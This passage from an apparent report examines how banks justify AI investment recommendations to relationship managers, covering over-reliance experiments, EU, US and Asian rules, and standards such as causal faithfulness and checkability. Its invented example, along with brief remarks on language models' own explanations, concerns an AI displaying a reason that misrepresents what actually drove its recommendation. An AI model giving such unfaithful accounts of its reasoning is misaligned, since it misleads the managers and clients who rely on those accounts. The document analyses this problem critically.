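| Right | Refuses | Under-reliance | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong | Follows | Over-reliance, if her own judgement would have been better | 24 | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong | Refuses | Appropriate refusal | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| | | **Recommendations followed** | 80 | 90 | 80 |
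| | | **Good decisions** | 62 | 66 | 86 |

A bank that measured only how often managers accepted the advice would choose the convincing reasons and conclude that the informative ones had no effect. Counting good decisions ranks the options correctly here, but it can also mislead. The convincing reasons make managers worse at refusing bad advice, yet they produce four more good decisions than no reasons because most of the advice is right, as it was for the German bank's customers. If the system later became less accurate, the same reasons would do harm.

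It is safer to report the share of right advice that managers follow separately from the share of wrong advice that they refuse. The convincing reasons raise the first share from 80% to 90% but lower the second from 20% to 10%. The informative reasons raise the first to about 97% and the second to about 60%.

Trust has the same weakness as acceptance, since a manager can trust a system too much. Trust can also change when the advice stays the same. The *Trustworthy FinAInce* experiment with American adults used advice on eight personal finance decisions, written in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online community. For each decision, the facts, main reasoning and recommendation were the same in all three styles. Some of the source labels were deliberately wrong.

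The style affected participants' ratings more broadly than the label did. When they ranked all three versions without labels, they liked the financial planner's style best. Participants' trust in the advice was the strongest predictor of how willing they would be to follow it. Part of this link is to be expected, because the same people answered both questions about the same text and nobody had to act on the advice. But it suggests that a bank could make its managers more willing to follow recommendations by rewriting the reasons in a more professional style, even if the recommendations were no better.

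### Explanations of advice that is often wrong

To study reliance properly, researchers need to know which advice is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to decide whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged twelve cars with advice from an AI, and 102 of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation of the inputs behind the advice. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that its advice was wrong half the time.

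They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The second count is a strict measure of over-reliance because the person's own judgement was better. On average, each person made 0.6 switches to a right answer and about 1.0 to a wrong one.

The researchers also asked participants how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. They used the answers to estimate how perceived transparency was related to spoiled answers:

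| Path from perceived transparency to spoiled answers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The signs and relative sizes matter more here than the units. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent had fewer answers spoiled by it, which is the benefit designers hope for. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, both of which were associated with more spoiled answers. Together, these two paths outweighed the benefit.

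A relationship manager could respond the same way. A clear chart might help her see that the system had used an old rating. The chart might also make her think that the system was thorough and that any mistake would be the system's fault, so she might check less.

The study supports this account less strongly than its table suggests, because the researchers measured perceived transparency after the task, along with trust and responsibility, rather than assigning it at random. Someone who had often followed the AI might have said afterwards that she trusted it, and her trust would then be a result of her reliance instead of its cause.

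The researchers did assign the explanations at random, and the simple comparison between the two groups shows a much weaker effect. The explanations made the AI seem somewhat more transparent. People who saw them spoiled about 0.3 more answers out of twelve on average (a correlation of 0.105), but with 200 participants, that difference could easily be chance. The explanations had almost no correlation with corrected answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations make people follow wrong advice, but it gives no sign that they helped people resist it.

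Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that their AI, which was wrong half the time, may have made more noticeable errors than a normal system, which could have made participants more cautious. The participants also had little at stake when judging cars, whereas a relationship manager has to answer to her client and her employer.

Earlier research raised the same concern. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bauer and others found that people can adjust their decisions too far towards an AI's predictions and do worse, especially when the predictions come with explanations. They also cite 2024 work by Lu and Zhang in which clear explanations helped people improve on an AI's results. The trial with professional fraud analysts and other participants falls between the two, since some versions of SHAP increased participants' confidence but none reliably made them more accurate.

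These results fit together if an explanation's effect depends on whether it contains information the reader can check. A manager can compare "time horizon: 2 years" with what her client told her last month. She has no similar way to check a bar of 40 points for risk reduction, so she can only decide whether to believe it. None of these experiments tested this idea directly.

### A trial with relationship managers

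A bank could run the missing trial itself, but it would first have to decide which recommendations are right. The studies of loans and cars had clear answers, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't and each car had a known price. The result of an investment is a much poorer guide to whether the recommendation was right, because Fund B might do better than Fund E next year by luck, even if Fund E was the better choice for the client.

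One solution is to use test cases with planted errors. The invented client's file could contain the mistyped horizon of 2 years next to a meeting note saying she needs the money in 20 years. A manager who notices should correct the horizon instead of accepting Fund B, whatever the markets do afterwards. Some managers would see only "Fund B lowers this client's risk", and others would see the complete screen with its unconfirmed horizon and rejected alternatives. The trial would also need cases without errors, because otherwise a screen that made managers suspicious of everything would appear to work well.

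Managers would record their own view before seeing the recommendation, as the German bankers did. Otherwise, the bank couldn't distinguish a manager who followed wrong advice against her better judgement from one who would have made the same mistake alone. However, writing down a view first may change how she treats the recommendation, so the results might not apply to managers who see the recommendation first.

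The trial would have to be larger than Yang and colleagues' study. If the complete screen raised the share of wrong recommendations that managers refuse from 20% to 40%, the bank would need about 80 wrong recommendations per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With errors in 30% of the test cases, that is about 270 cases per screen. The 27 German bankers judged 270 loans in total, so the bank would need at least twice as many judgements, and more if each manager tended to treat all her cases alike. Planting more errors would reduce the number of cases needed, but managers who kept finding mistakes would soon check more carefully than they do at work.

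## What law and supervisors require of the reason

A bank that recommends Fund B to the fictional client must be able to show that the fund suits her, and it must understand and control the software that selected the fund. The reason "Fund B lowers this client's risk" helps with the first duty because it states a fact about the fund and the client. It does little for the second, which covers the software's alert, filter and scores.

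A recommendation can be suitable for reasons that had no part in producing it. A banker who picked a fund on instinct and then checked thoroughly that it suited the client could satisfy the rules on advice. The rules on models concern the actual reasons for a recommendation, but they mostly require the bank as a whole to know them, without specifying what the relationship manager sees.

### The European suitability report

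MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a bank to give a retail client a suitability report before she trades on its advice. The report must outline the advice and explain how it fits her objectives and circumstances, including how long she wants to invest, her knowledge and experience, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss. Wealthy people generally count as retail clients too. Those with enough experience can ask the bank to treat them as professionals, but then they get a report only if they request one.

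When the bank recommends a switch, such as selling the bond to buy Fund B, it must also analyse the costs and benefits and tell the client whether the benefits are greater. The switch in this invented example costs €1,500, which the bank can't compare with 40 risk-reduction points because they have no common unit. It would have to describe the benefit in terms the client can weigh, for example that she would no longer have 15% of her portfolio in one weakened borrower's bond.

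The bank must also assess whether equivalent products could meet the client's needs, taking account of their cost and complexity, so it would have to consider Fund E if it regards the two funds as equivalent. It must be able to show that it made this comparison, but the client's report doesn't have to name the fund it did not recommend.

None of these rules requires the report to give the actual basis for the recommendation. If Fund B suits the client, the report can leave out the acceptance points and still be complete. But the report has to refer to the investment term, so it could expose the mistyped horizon. A client who means to invest for 20 years has a good chance of noticing if the report says Fund B fits her plan to invest for two.

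### ESMA's statement and the AI Act

In *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains how MiFID II applies to AI. The statement creates no new law, and ESMA calls it initial guidance. It covers both AI that helps a bank give advice and chatbots such as ChatGPT that staff use on their own, with or without their managers' approval. Management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

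ESMA wants firms to check the accuracy of information before it enters an AI system and to review the results often enough afterwards. The first check should catch errors such as an investment horizon entered as 2 years instead of 20. Firms should also have controls that align recommendations with the client's finances, objectives, knowledge and experience. They should test their systems more thoroughly where AI has the most influence on services to clients.

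The statement comes closest to addressing the actual basis for a recommendation in its section on records. ESMA expects firms to document the decision-making processes, data sources and algorithms they use, and any changes over time. A bank that kept only the sentences on its screens would not meet this expectation. But the statement doesn't specify whether the records must allow someone to reconstruct a single recommendation, or how faithfully a displayed reason should reflect the actual basis. ESMA also lists the opacity of AI systems as a risk, and asks that information for clients about the firm's use of AI be clear, fair and not misleading.

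The EU's AI Act imposes much stricter duties on a list of high-risk uses. The financial uses listed are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. Investment advice is not listed, so recommending funds doesn't make a tool high-risk. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision doesn't cover such a tool either, because that right applies only to high-risk uses. A private bank should still be careful about reusing its models. If it used the same client data and software to decide whether a client can borrow against their portfolio, that use could fall under the creditworthiness entry.

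### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank whose managers review every recommendation would naturally argue that its decisions aren't based solely on automated processing.

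The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to erase what she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

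The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender drew strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

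Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the result depends on a factual finding about how strongly the lender relied on the score. A bank can't avoid Article 22 just by putting a person between the software and the client. If its managers passed on nearly every recommendation unchanged, the software could be said to play the determining role. That would be harder to say of the German savings bank, where the bankers' final advice matched the AI's 70% of the time.

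Even so, the ruling probably doesn't cover most recommendations that go through a manager. The client can still refuse Fund B after the manager decides, whereas the woman in the SCHUFA case had no say in whether she got the loan. The recommendation therefore doesn't obviously affect the client as significantly as a refused loan would. The argument about a gap in legal protection is also weaker when the same bank calculates the score and gives the advice, although it applies again if the bank buys the score from another company that won't explain it.

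It is less clear whether Article 22 covers steps that nobody reviews. The filter in the invented example removed Fund F without showing it to the manager, so that step was entirely automatic. It is an open question whether missing out on a better fund is a "similarly significant" effect, and a small difference between two funds would make a poor test case. A service that trades for the client without asking her would come much closer to falling under Article 22. If the article applied, the bank would need one of the permitted grounds, such as her explicit consent. If it relied on consent or on the decision being necessary for a contract, it would also have to let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

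Other parts of the GDPR apply whether a person or the software decides. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the client can ask to see them. She could then find out that her file contains the wrong investment horizon. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's preferences or behaviour, and the acceptance points are such a prediction. The bank needs a lawful ground for making it even if the manager ignores it.

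### "Actually applied"

The clearest legal requirement to give the actual basis of a decision comes from the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

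The court that had to enforce that decision appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. He wanted the customer to receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

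The CJEU chose a different standard. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

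The words "actually applied" exclude a reason that is true of the result but had no part in producing it. A language model that wrote a rationale from the client's file and a fact sheet, without the scores, could meet this standard only by luck. An adequate explanation for the invented client would include the estimate of whether she would accept each fund, and probably also the fact that Fund F would have come first if her file had shown a horizon of at least 5 years.

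This right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so a client may not have it if the relationship manager really makes the decision. The GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions covered by that article. It could be argued that the requirement sometimes extends further, but it would be risky for a bank or a client to rely on that. The relationship manager has no right to an explanation of her own, even though she has to judge the output, because the law protects the person whose data the system uses.

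### Recommendations and bank models in the United States

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations that brokers make to individuals, however wealthy. A broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the client's best interest and must not put its own interest ahead of the client's. The broker must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, and disclose material conflicts of interest. The rule doesn't generally require a written rationale for each recommendation, and it doesn't address how software selected the product. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under a different law.

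In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed more directly at such software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have required firms to eliminate conflicts of interest in which their predictive technology put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, or to neutralise the effect of those conflicts. To comply, firms would have had to find out what their systems were optimising, which is part of the actual basis of a recommendation. The invented ranking doesn't use the bank's earnings, but a supervisor might have asked whether the acceptance points served the client or the bank's sales.

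FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reminded its members in a 2024 notice that its existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report warns that the reasoning of AI agents working through several steps can be hard to trace, and mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used. Such logs would help reconstruct a recommendation but wouldn't fully show what it was based on.

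Bank regulators address the models themselves. In April 2026, three agencies replaced the guidance that had shaped American model management since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to test a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it in use. Experts should have enough independence and influence to challenge the model and bring about changes. Where examining the theory behind a model is less practical, a bank may assess its design using "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models. Explanation methods are therefore one option among several, and the guidance doesn't require an explanation of each recommendation.

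The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The Federal Reserve can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

The guidance would cover only part of the invented bank's system. Its definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might exclude the alert. It would include a statistical model that estimated how likely the client was to accept. Generative AI is outside the guidance's scope, so the guidance would set no specific standard for a language model that turned the scores into the displayed reason, though the bank's other controls should cover that model.

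*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew an older handbook booklet that had asked banks to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its use. The bulletin also said that bank regulators would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), a law firm's note, nevertheless treats the request as a sign that formal guidance will follow. It quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI.

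### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

The rules in three other financial centres divide in much the same way.

| Place | Rules on the advice | Rules on the system | Do they require the actual basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Suitability rules derived from MiFID II, and a duty to help retail customers make informed decisions | The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) model risk principles for banks | For the client, no. Model users should understand a model's merits and limits |
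| Singapore | A reasonable basis for recommendations, with possible exemptions for wealthy clients | The Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on AI and data analytics | Partly. On request, people should learn which data a decision used and how the data affected it |
| Hong Kong | Suitability, with a record of why the firm made the recommendation | The Securities and Futures Commission's 2024 circular on generative AI language models | Not expressly. The circular relies on testing and human review |

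The British PRA's principles are unusual in considering people in the relationship manager's position. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares several countries' guidelines on model risk. It was published by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors. The paper reports that under the PRA's principles, banks should communicate a model's merits and limitations to its users. A manager who recommends what a model ranks first is presumably one of those users. If her screen doesn't show that the ranking includes a guess about the client's answer, it is hard to argue that she understands the model's limitations. However, the principles were written for banks' management of models, and a general training session might be enough to satisfy them.

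Singapore's principles are the closest of the three to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but they are not binding law. They also call for channels through which people can ask about, appeal and request reviews of AI-driven decisions that affect them. Hong Kong's circular treats using a language model to give clients investment recommendations or advice as high-risk. It expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, but that check doesn't cover reasons that misrepresent how the recommendation was produced, only wrong figures.

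In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also addresses the question behind the SCHUFA case. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how far profiling led to the decision. A manager who can see only one sentence about Fund B has less opportunity for meaningful involvement than a manager who can see both funds' scores.

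### What supervisors expect from explanation methods

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, giving their own views rather than official policy, argue that many existing guidelines are difficult to apply to complex AI. Only a couple of the guidelines they reviewed mention explainability directly. The others imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic, have independent experts validate it and let business staff question its assumptions. Banks also have to examine complex, important models more closely, which increases the need for explanation where it is hardest to provide.

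The paper lists weaknesses of methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals that much of the technical research also reports. Their explanations can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and there is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. The paper gives a similar warning about language models' explanations of their own answers. This acknowledgement is useful because it comes from people who advise supervisors, and it means that a bank can't ensure its reasons are adequate just by attaching a SHAP chart to every recommendation.

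Supervisors still recommend these methods because they lack better ones. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. In one of its examples, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, a customer learns that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle and 20% on her location. This explanation leaves 10% unaccounted for and doesn't name the baseline, although it sounds clear.

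The paper recommends combining several methods and setting explanation standards according to the risk of each use. It would also let banks use a complex model that falls somewhat short of those standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than a simpler one. Safeguards would include repeated stability tests, closer human oversight and mechanisms that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions.

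This exception would be hard to apply to investment recommendations, because a bank can measure how well a model predicts what clients will accept much more easily than whether the recommendations left them better off. A model could then be exempted from explanation because it predicts sales well. Before granting an exemption, a supervisor would have to require a measure of what clients gain.

Human oversight is also a weak safeguard if the overseer depends on the same inadequate explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they use, because other companies supplied the models. Guidelines differ on what a firm should do about this. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it, whereas Japanese guidance accepts validation based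 on the best information available. The Emirati rule would exclude nearly all large language models, since even their developers can't fully explain them.

Supervisors broadly agree that different readers need different explanations. The Swiss regulator FINMA examined explainability in more depth where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. The CFA Institute, a professional association for investment managers, published a report on the needs of different audiences in 2025, *Explainable AI in Finance*. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give only senior management, consumers and regulators as examples of such audiences. A relationship manager needs a different explanation because she has to find errors in the recommendation, which requires more detail than a client would want, and she usually can't read the technical file that a supervisor would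 ask for.

### What the invented bank would have to write down

The table applies these duties to the invented recommendation, assuming that the client is a retail investor and that the bank calculated everything correctly. A supervisor or court could disagree with some entries. "Fund B lowers this client's risk" would not be enough on its own in any of the documents, except perhaps the screen.

| Document | Must it mention Fund E? | The €1,500 cost? | The bank's interest? |
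|---|---|---|---|
| Reason on the manager's screen | No | No | No |
| EU suitability report | No | Not in the explanation of suitability | No |
| EU analysis of the switch | No | Yes, compared with the benefits | No |
| EU file on equivalent products | Yes, if the bank considers it equivalent | Yes, for both funds | No |
| EU cost disclosure to the client | No | Yes | Yes, if a fund company pays the bank |
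| US best-interest assessment | Yes, as an available alternative | Yes | Yes, and the client must learn of material conflicts |
| GDPR explanation, if Article 22 applies | Possibly, to show what would change the result | No | Only if the system used it together with her data |
| Model documentation | No, but it must describe the ranking | Only if the model uses costs | It should record that the ranking ignores it |

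The screen complies because none of these rules prescribes how a reason given to an employee must be worded. The bank could still be in difficulty if the sentence on the screen were all the manager had. She could not write the suitability report from it, because it leaves out the client's knowledge, horizon and capacity for loss. She would also struggle to answer if the client asked whether a safer fund was available.

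Fund E causes the most serious legal problem. A supervisor who opened the file would find that the bank recommended Fund B, which lowers risk less than Fund E and earns the bank €600 a year more. The innocent explanation is that the client was more likely to accept Fund B. A bank could defend that, particularly if the manager discussed both funds with her, but the screen shows a different reason. If the bank had stored only the displayed reason, it could not use its own records to rebut the suspicion that it chose Fund B for the extra €600.

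The bank therefore has an interest in recording the actual basis even where no rule requires it for a single recommendation. It would need to keep both funds' scores from that day, the version of the model that produced them, and evidence that the bank's earnings were not an input. It would also need to keep the list of products the filter removed and the 2-year horizon that excluded Fund F.

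## Competing standards for an adequate justification

The legal rules don't settle whether "Fund B lowers this client's risk" is a good enough reason to give a manager. That depends on whether the reason is meant to describe how the software reached its result, support the purchase, help the manager find mistakes, or reveal everything that matters to the choice. Each aim leads to a different standard, and defenders of these standards mostly write about medicine, law and credit, not investments.

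### What moved the system

Under the causal standard, a displayed reason must be what led the system to its recommendation. The best argument for this standard is that a manager can't foresee a system's mistakes without knowing what drives it. If she knows that estimated acceptance put Fund B ahead of Fund E, she will be wary of the ranking for a client whose attitude to investing has recently changed. If she thinks the system picked the fund that lowers risk most, she may check the risk figures and find nothing wrong, because those figures are correct.

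American credit law applies a version of this standard. As Barocas and colleagues explain, a lender that turns down an applicant must disclose "the actual reasons for denial" and can't leave out a principal one. But official guidance lets the lender find these reasons by comparing the applicant either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The lender can also give the reason as just "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short.

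A strict causal standard would exclude explanations that only approximate a model, such as LIME's. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, point out that the black box "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions" even when a simpler function explains them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. An approximation could help a relationship manager in the same way if it were accurate for the cases she sees.

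A more serious problem is that a faithful account can describe bad advice. If a screen displayed the invented client's mistyped horizon along with the rest of the calculation, it would fully meet the causal standard, but the advice would still be wrong. Defenders of this standard can reply that the manager needs this account to spot the error. That is a good reason to show it to her, but it means the account helps her test the advice and doesn't justify it.

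By the causal standard, the sentence on the screen is adequate for the sale of the bond but not for the choice of Fund B over Fund E, because acceptance decided that choice.

### People also misreport their reasons

Many human explanations would fail the causal standard too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

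In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, which doubled the rate of related answers in a later task from 10% to 20%. For example, memorising "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained naming Tide by saying that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices but infer them from general ideas about which causes are plausible.

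The evidence is more mixed than these examples suggest. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their own reasons, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, experimenters secretly gave them the other, and they then explained why they had preferred the face they were given. But it also cites evidence that people can tell reasonably well what drives their decisions.

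In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects and then describe how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with a model of the choices. Across five studies, the descriptions' accuracy varied considerably but was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. Weighing a fund's risk against its cost is more like this task than choosing between identical stockings, so bankers may know their own reasons fairly well.

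Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges, for example, sometimes decide on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. They think explanations of algorithms should resemble ordinary human reasons, which name the few factors that mattered most. In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides, although they would accept a stricter one for AI that was much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

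Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks this argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations. In the invented bank's case, the second premise looks weak even if the first is true. The bank can get a better explanation from the software with little effort, because it can rerun the ranking without the acceptance points but can't rerun a banker's decision without her prejudices.

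The invented screen would also fall short of the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose. They note that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that the most useful thing to disclose may be how the system weighed different factors. "Fund B lowers this client's risk" doesn't explain why the system recommended Fund B instead of another fund, or how it weighed risk against other factors.

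### A sound case, however the system found it

An alternative is to judge advice by the case for it and ignore where it came from. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between discovery and justification. A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but other chemists would accept it because of her experiments. On this view, the bank can justify Fund B with independent grounds, meaning evidence that it is good for the client, even if the software picked it at random.

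Much of the support for caring more about results than explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If tests are a better guide than theories, a hospital should prefer the system that performs best in tests, whether or not anyone can explain it.

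*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several writers have suggested that prioritizing interpretability could be a "lethal prejudice", because it may reduce accuracy. The paper defends interpretability, partly because doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. After reviewing arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The invented system would fall in the less worrying group, as long as the manager reviewing its recommendations can do more than approve them.

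Investment advice is harder to test than a drug. Suppose clients' yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the bank wants to show that clients who follow its system earn half a point more a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year, the bank would need about 6,300 clients in each group. In practice it would probably need more, because clients' returns depend on the same markets.

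A test also supports relying on a model only for the task tested. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could do without intensive care, some asthmatic patients might have died as a result. Likewise, if the bank has tested a ranking only on whether its recommendations are accepted, the test does not show whether they are good investment advice.

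Even good evidence for a fund may not be enough to justify recommending it, because there is often a sound case for several products, as there is for both Fund B and Fund E. A bank that looks for supporting reasons after its software has chosen a fund will nearly always find some.

Defenders of independent grounds can reply that the case for Fund B must include a comparison with the alternatives. If p_B and p_E are the client's chances of accepting each fund, and she keeps the bond if she refuses, the expected risk reduction is:

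Fund B: 40 × p_B

Fund E: 50 × p_E

Fund B does better if E's chance of acceptance (p_E) is less than 0.8 times Fund B's (p_B). For example, if p_B is 60% and p_E is 30%, the expected reduction is 24 points for Fund B and 15 points for E.

This argument is better than the bank's formula, which adds points for acceptance instead of multiplying by the probability of acceptance. The bank could therefore justify Fund B with a calculation that its system never made. But the argument fails if the manager can persuade the client to accept Fund E. The displayed sentence alone supports replacing the bond, but not choosing Fund B over Fund E.

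### Reasons the manager can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. It compiles 29 results on whether people given AI advice and explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did better in all five cases where the explanation let them check the answer.

It did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. One of the 21 failures involved predicting share prices. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the studies' results were already published, so they may have been more inclined to call the successful explanations checkable.

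Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI claims that there is a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the claim by following it, even if finding the path would have taken much longer. But if the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the closest, a path to that exit doesn't prove it. Fok and Weld expect that people would benefit from seeing the shortest paths to all three exits, though they didn't test this.

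The invented screen is like the maze with only one path drawn. The manager can confirm from the fact sheets that Fund B is less risky than the bond, but the sentence doesn't compare Fund B with the other funds. If the screen showed how much each fund would lower the client's risk, she could see that Fund E would lower it more.

The cost of checking matters too. A switch costs the client €1,500. If 5% of proposed switches are mistakes and a check catches half of them, each check saves €37.50 in switching costs on average. That might cover a few minutes of the manager's time, but not an hour.

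For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than checkability. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the argument later, and that argument can still prove the answer right. Their view relies on the same distinction between discovery and justification, but also requires that the decision-maker can follow the proof.

This standard is of some use for investment advice because the manager can check much of what the advice depends on, including the client's horizon, the fees and whether the client would really refuse Fund E. Nobody can check today whether Fund B will do well, and Fok and Weld accept that this kind of uncertainty limits what any explanation can achieve.

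Checking can also lead the manager to reject good advice. Suppose Fund B is the better proposal because the client would never accept Fund E. If the reason shown on the screen is that Fund B lowers her risk the most, the manager may find that this is false and reject the fund. Fok and Weld call this being "right for the wrong reason".

A checkable reason can also leave out how the options on the screen were chosen. The manager could verify every figure for Fund B and Fund E without learning that the filter had removed Fund F. Fok and Weld's case against faithfulness is weaker here, because it concerns isolated decisions and they accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a system over time. A relationship manager sees recommendations from the same system every week. If she learns that its filter relies on unconfirmed investment horizons, she can check them for all her clients.

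### Omissions that would change the decision

Under the disclosure standard, a reason is adequate only if it leaves out nothing that would change the client's or the manager's decision. The argument for this standard is that true statements can mislead. Barocas and colleagues describe how a lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have qualified with a higher income. Because lenders also set interest rates, the lender has to decide which loan the explanation refers to, and it could choose the most profitable one. The applicant might have qualified for a cheaper loan by reducing her debts, but she would not learn this from the explanation.

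The disclosure standard can require facts that the causal standard does not. The invented ranking ignores the bank's earnings, so a faithful account of it could omit that the bank earns more from Fund B. The disclosure standard requires the bank to mention this because a client who knew it might ask for Fund E.

This standard is hard to meet in full because the bank would need to know what could change each person's mind. Barocas and colleagues call a similar difficulty an autonomy paradox. A lender would have to find out about a person's health, family and plans to choose the most useful facts for her, and this intrusion would itself reduce her autonomy. They contrast lenders with lawyers, who also learn private facts but have a duty to act in their clients' interests. A relationship manager falls between the two because she must recommend suitable products but works for the bank that sells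 them.

Disclosing everything would not solve the problem. Zerilli and colleagues warn that too much detail in an explanation can make a decision less transparent, and Barocas and colleagues note that enough explanations could eventually reveal a company's whole model. The bank could instead test which facts matter by showing an additional fact to a random half of its managers and comparing their decisions with those of the other half. But a fact that hardly changes the average decision could still be decisive for a few clients, so managers would need a way to look it up.

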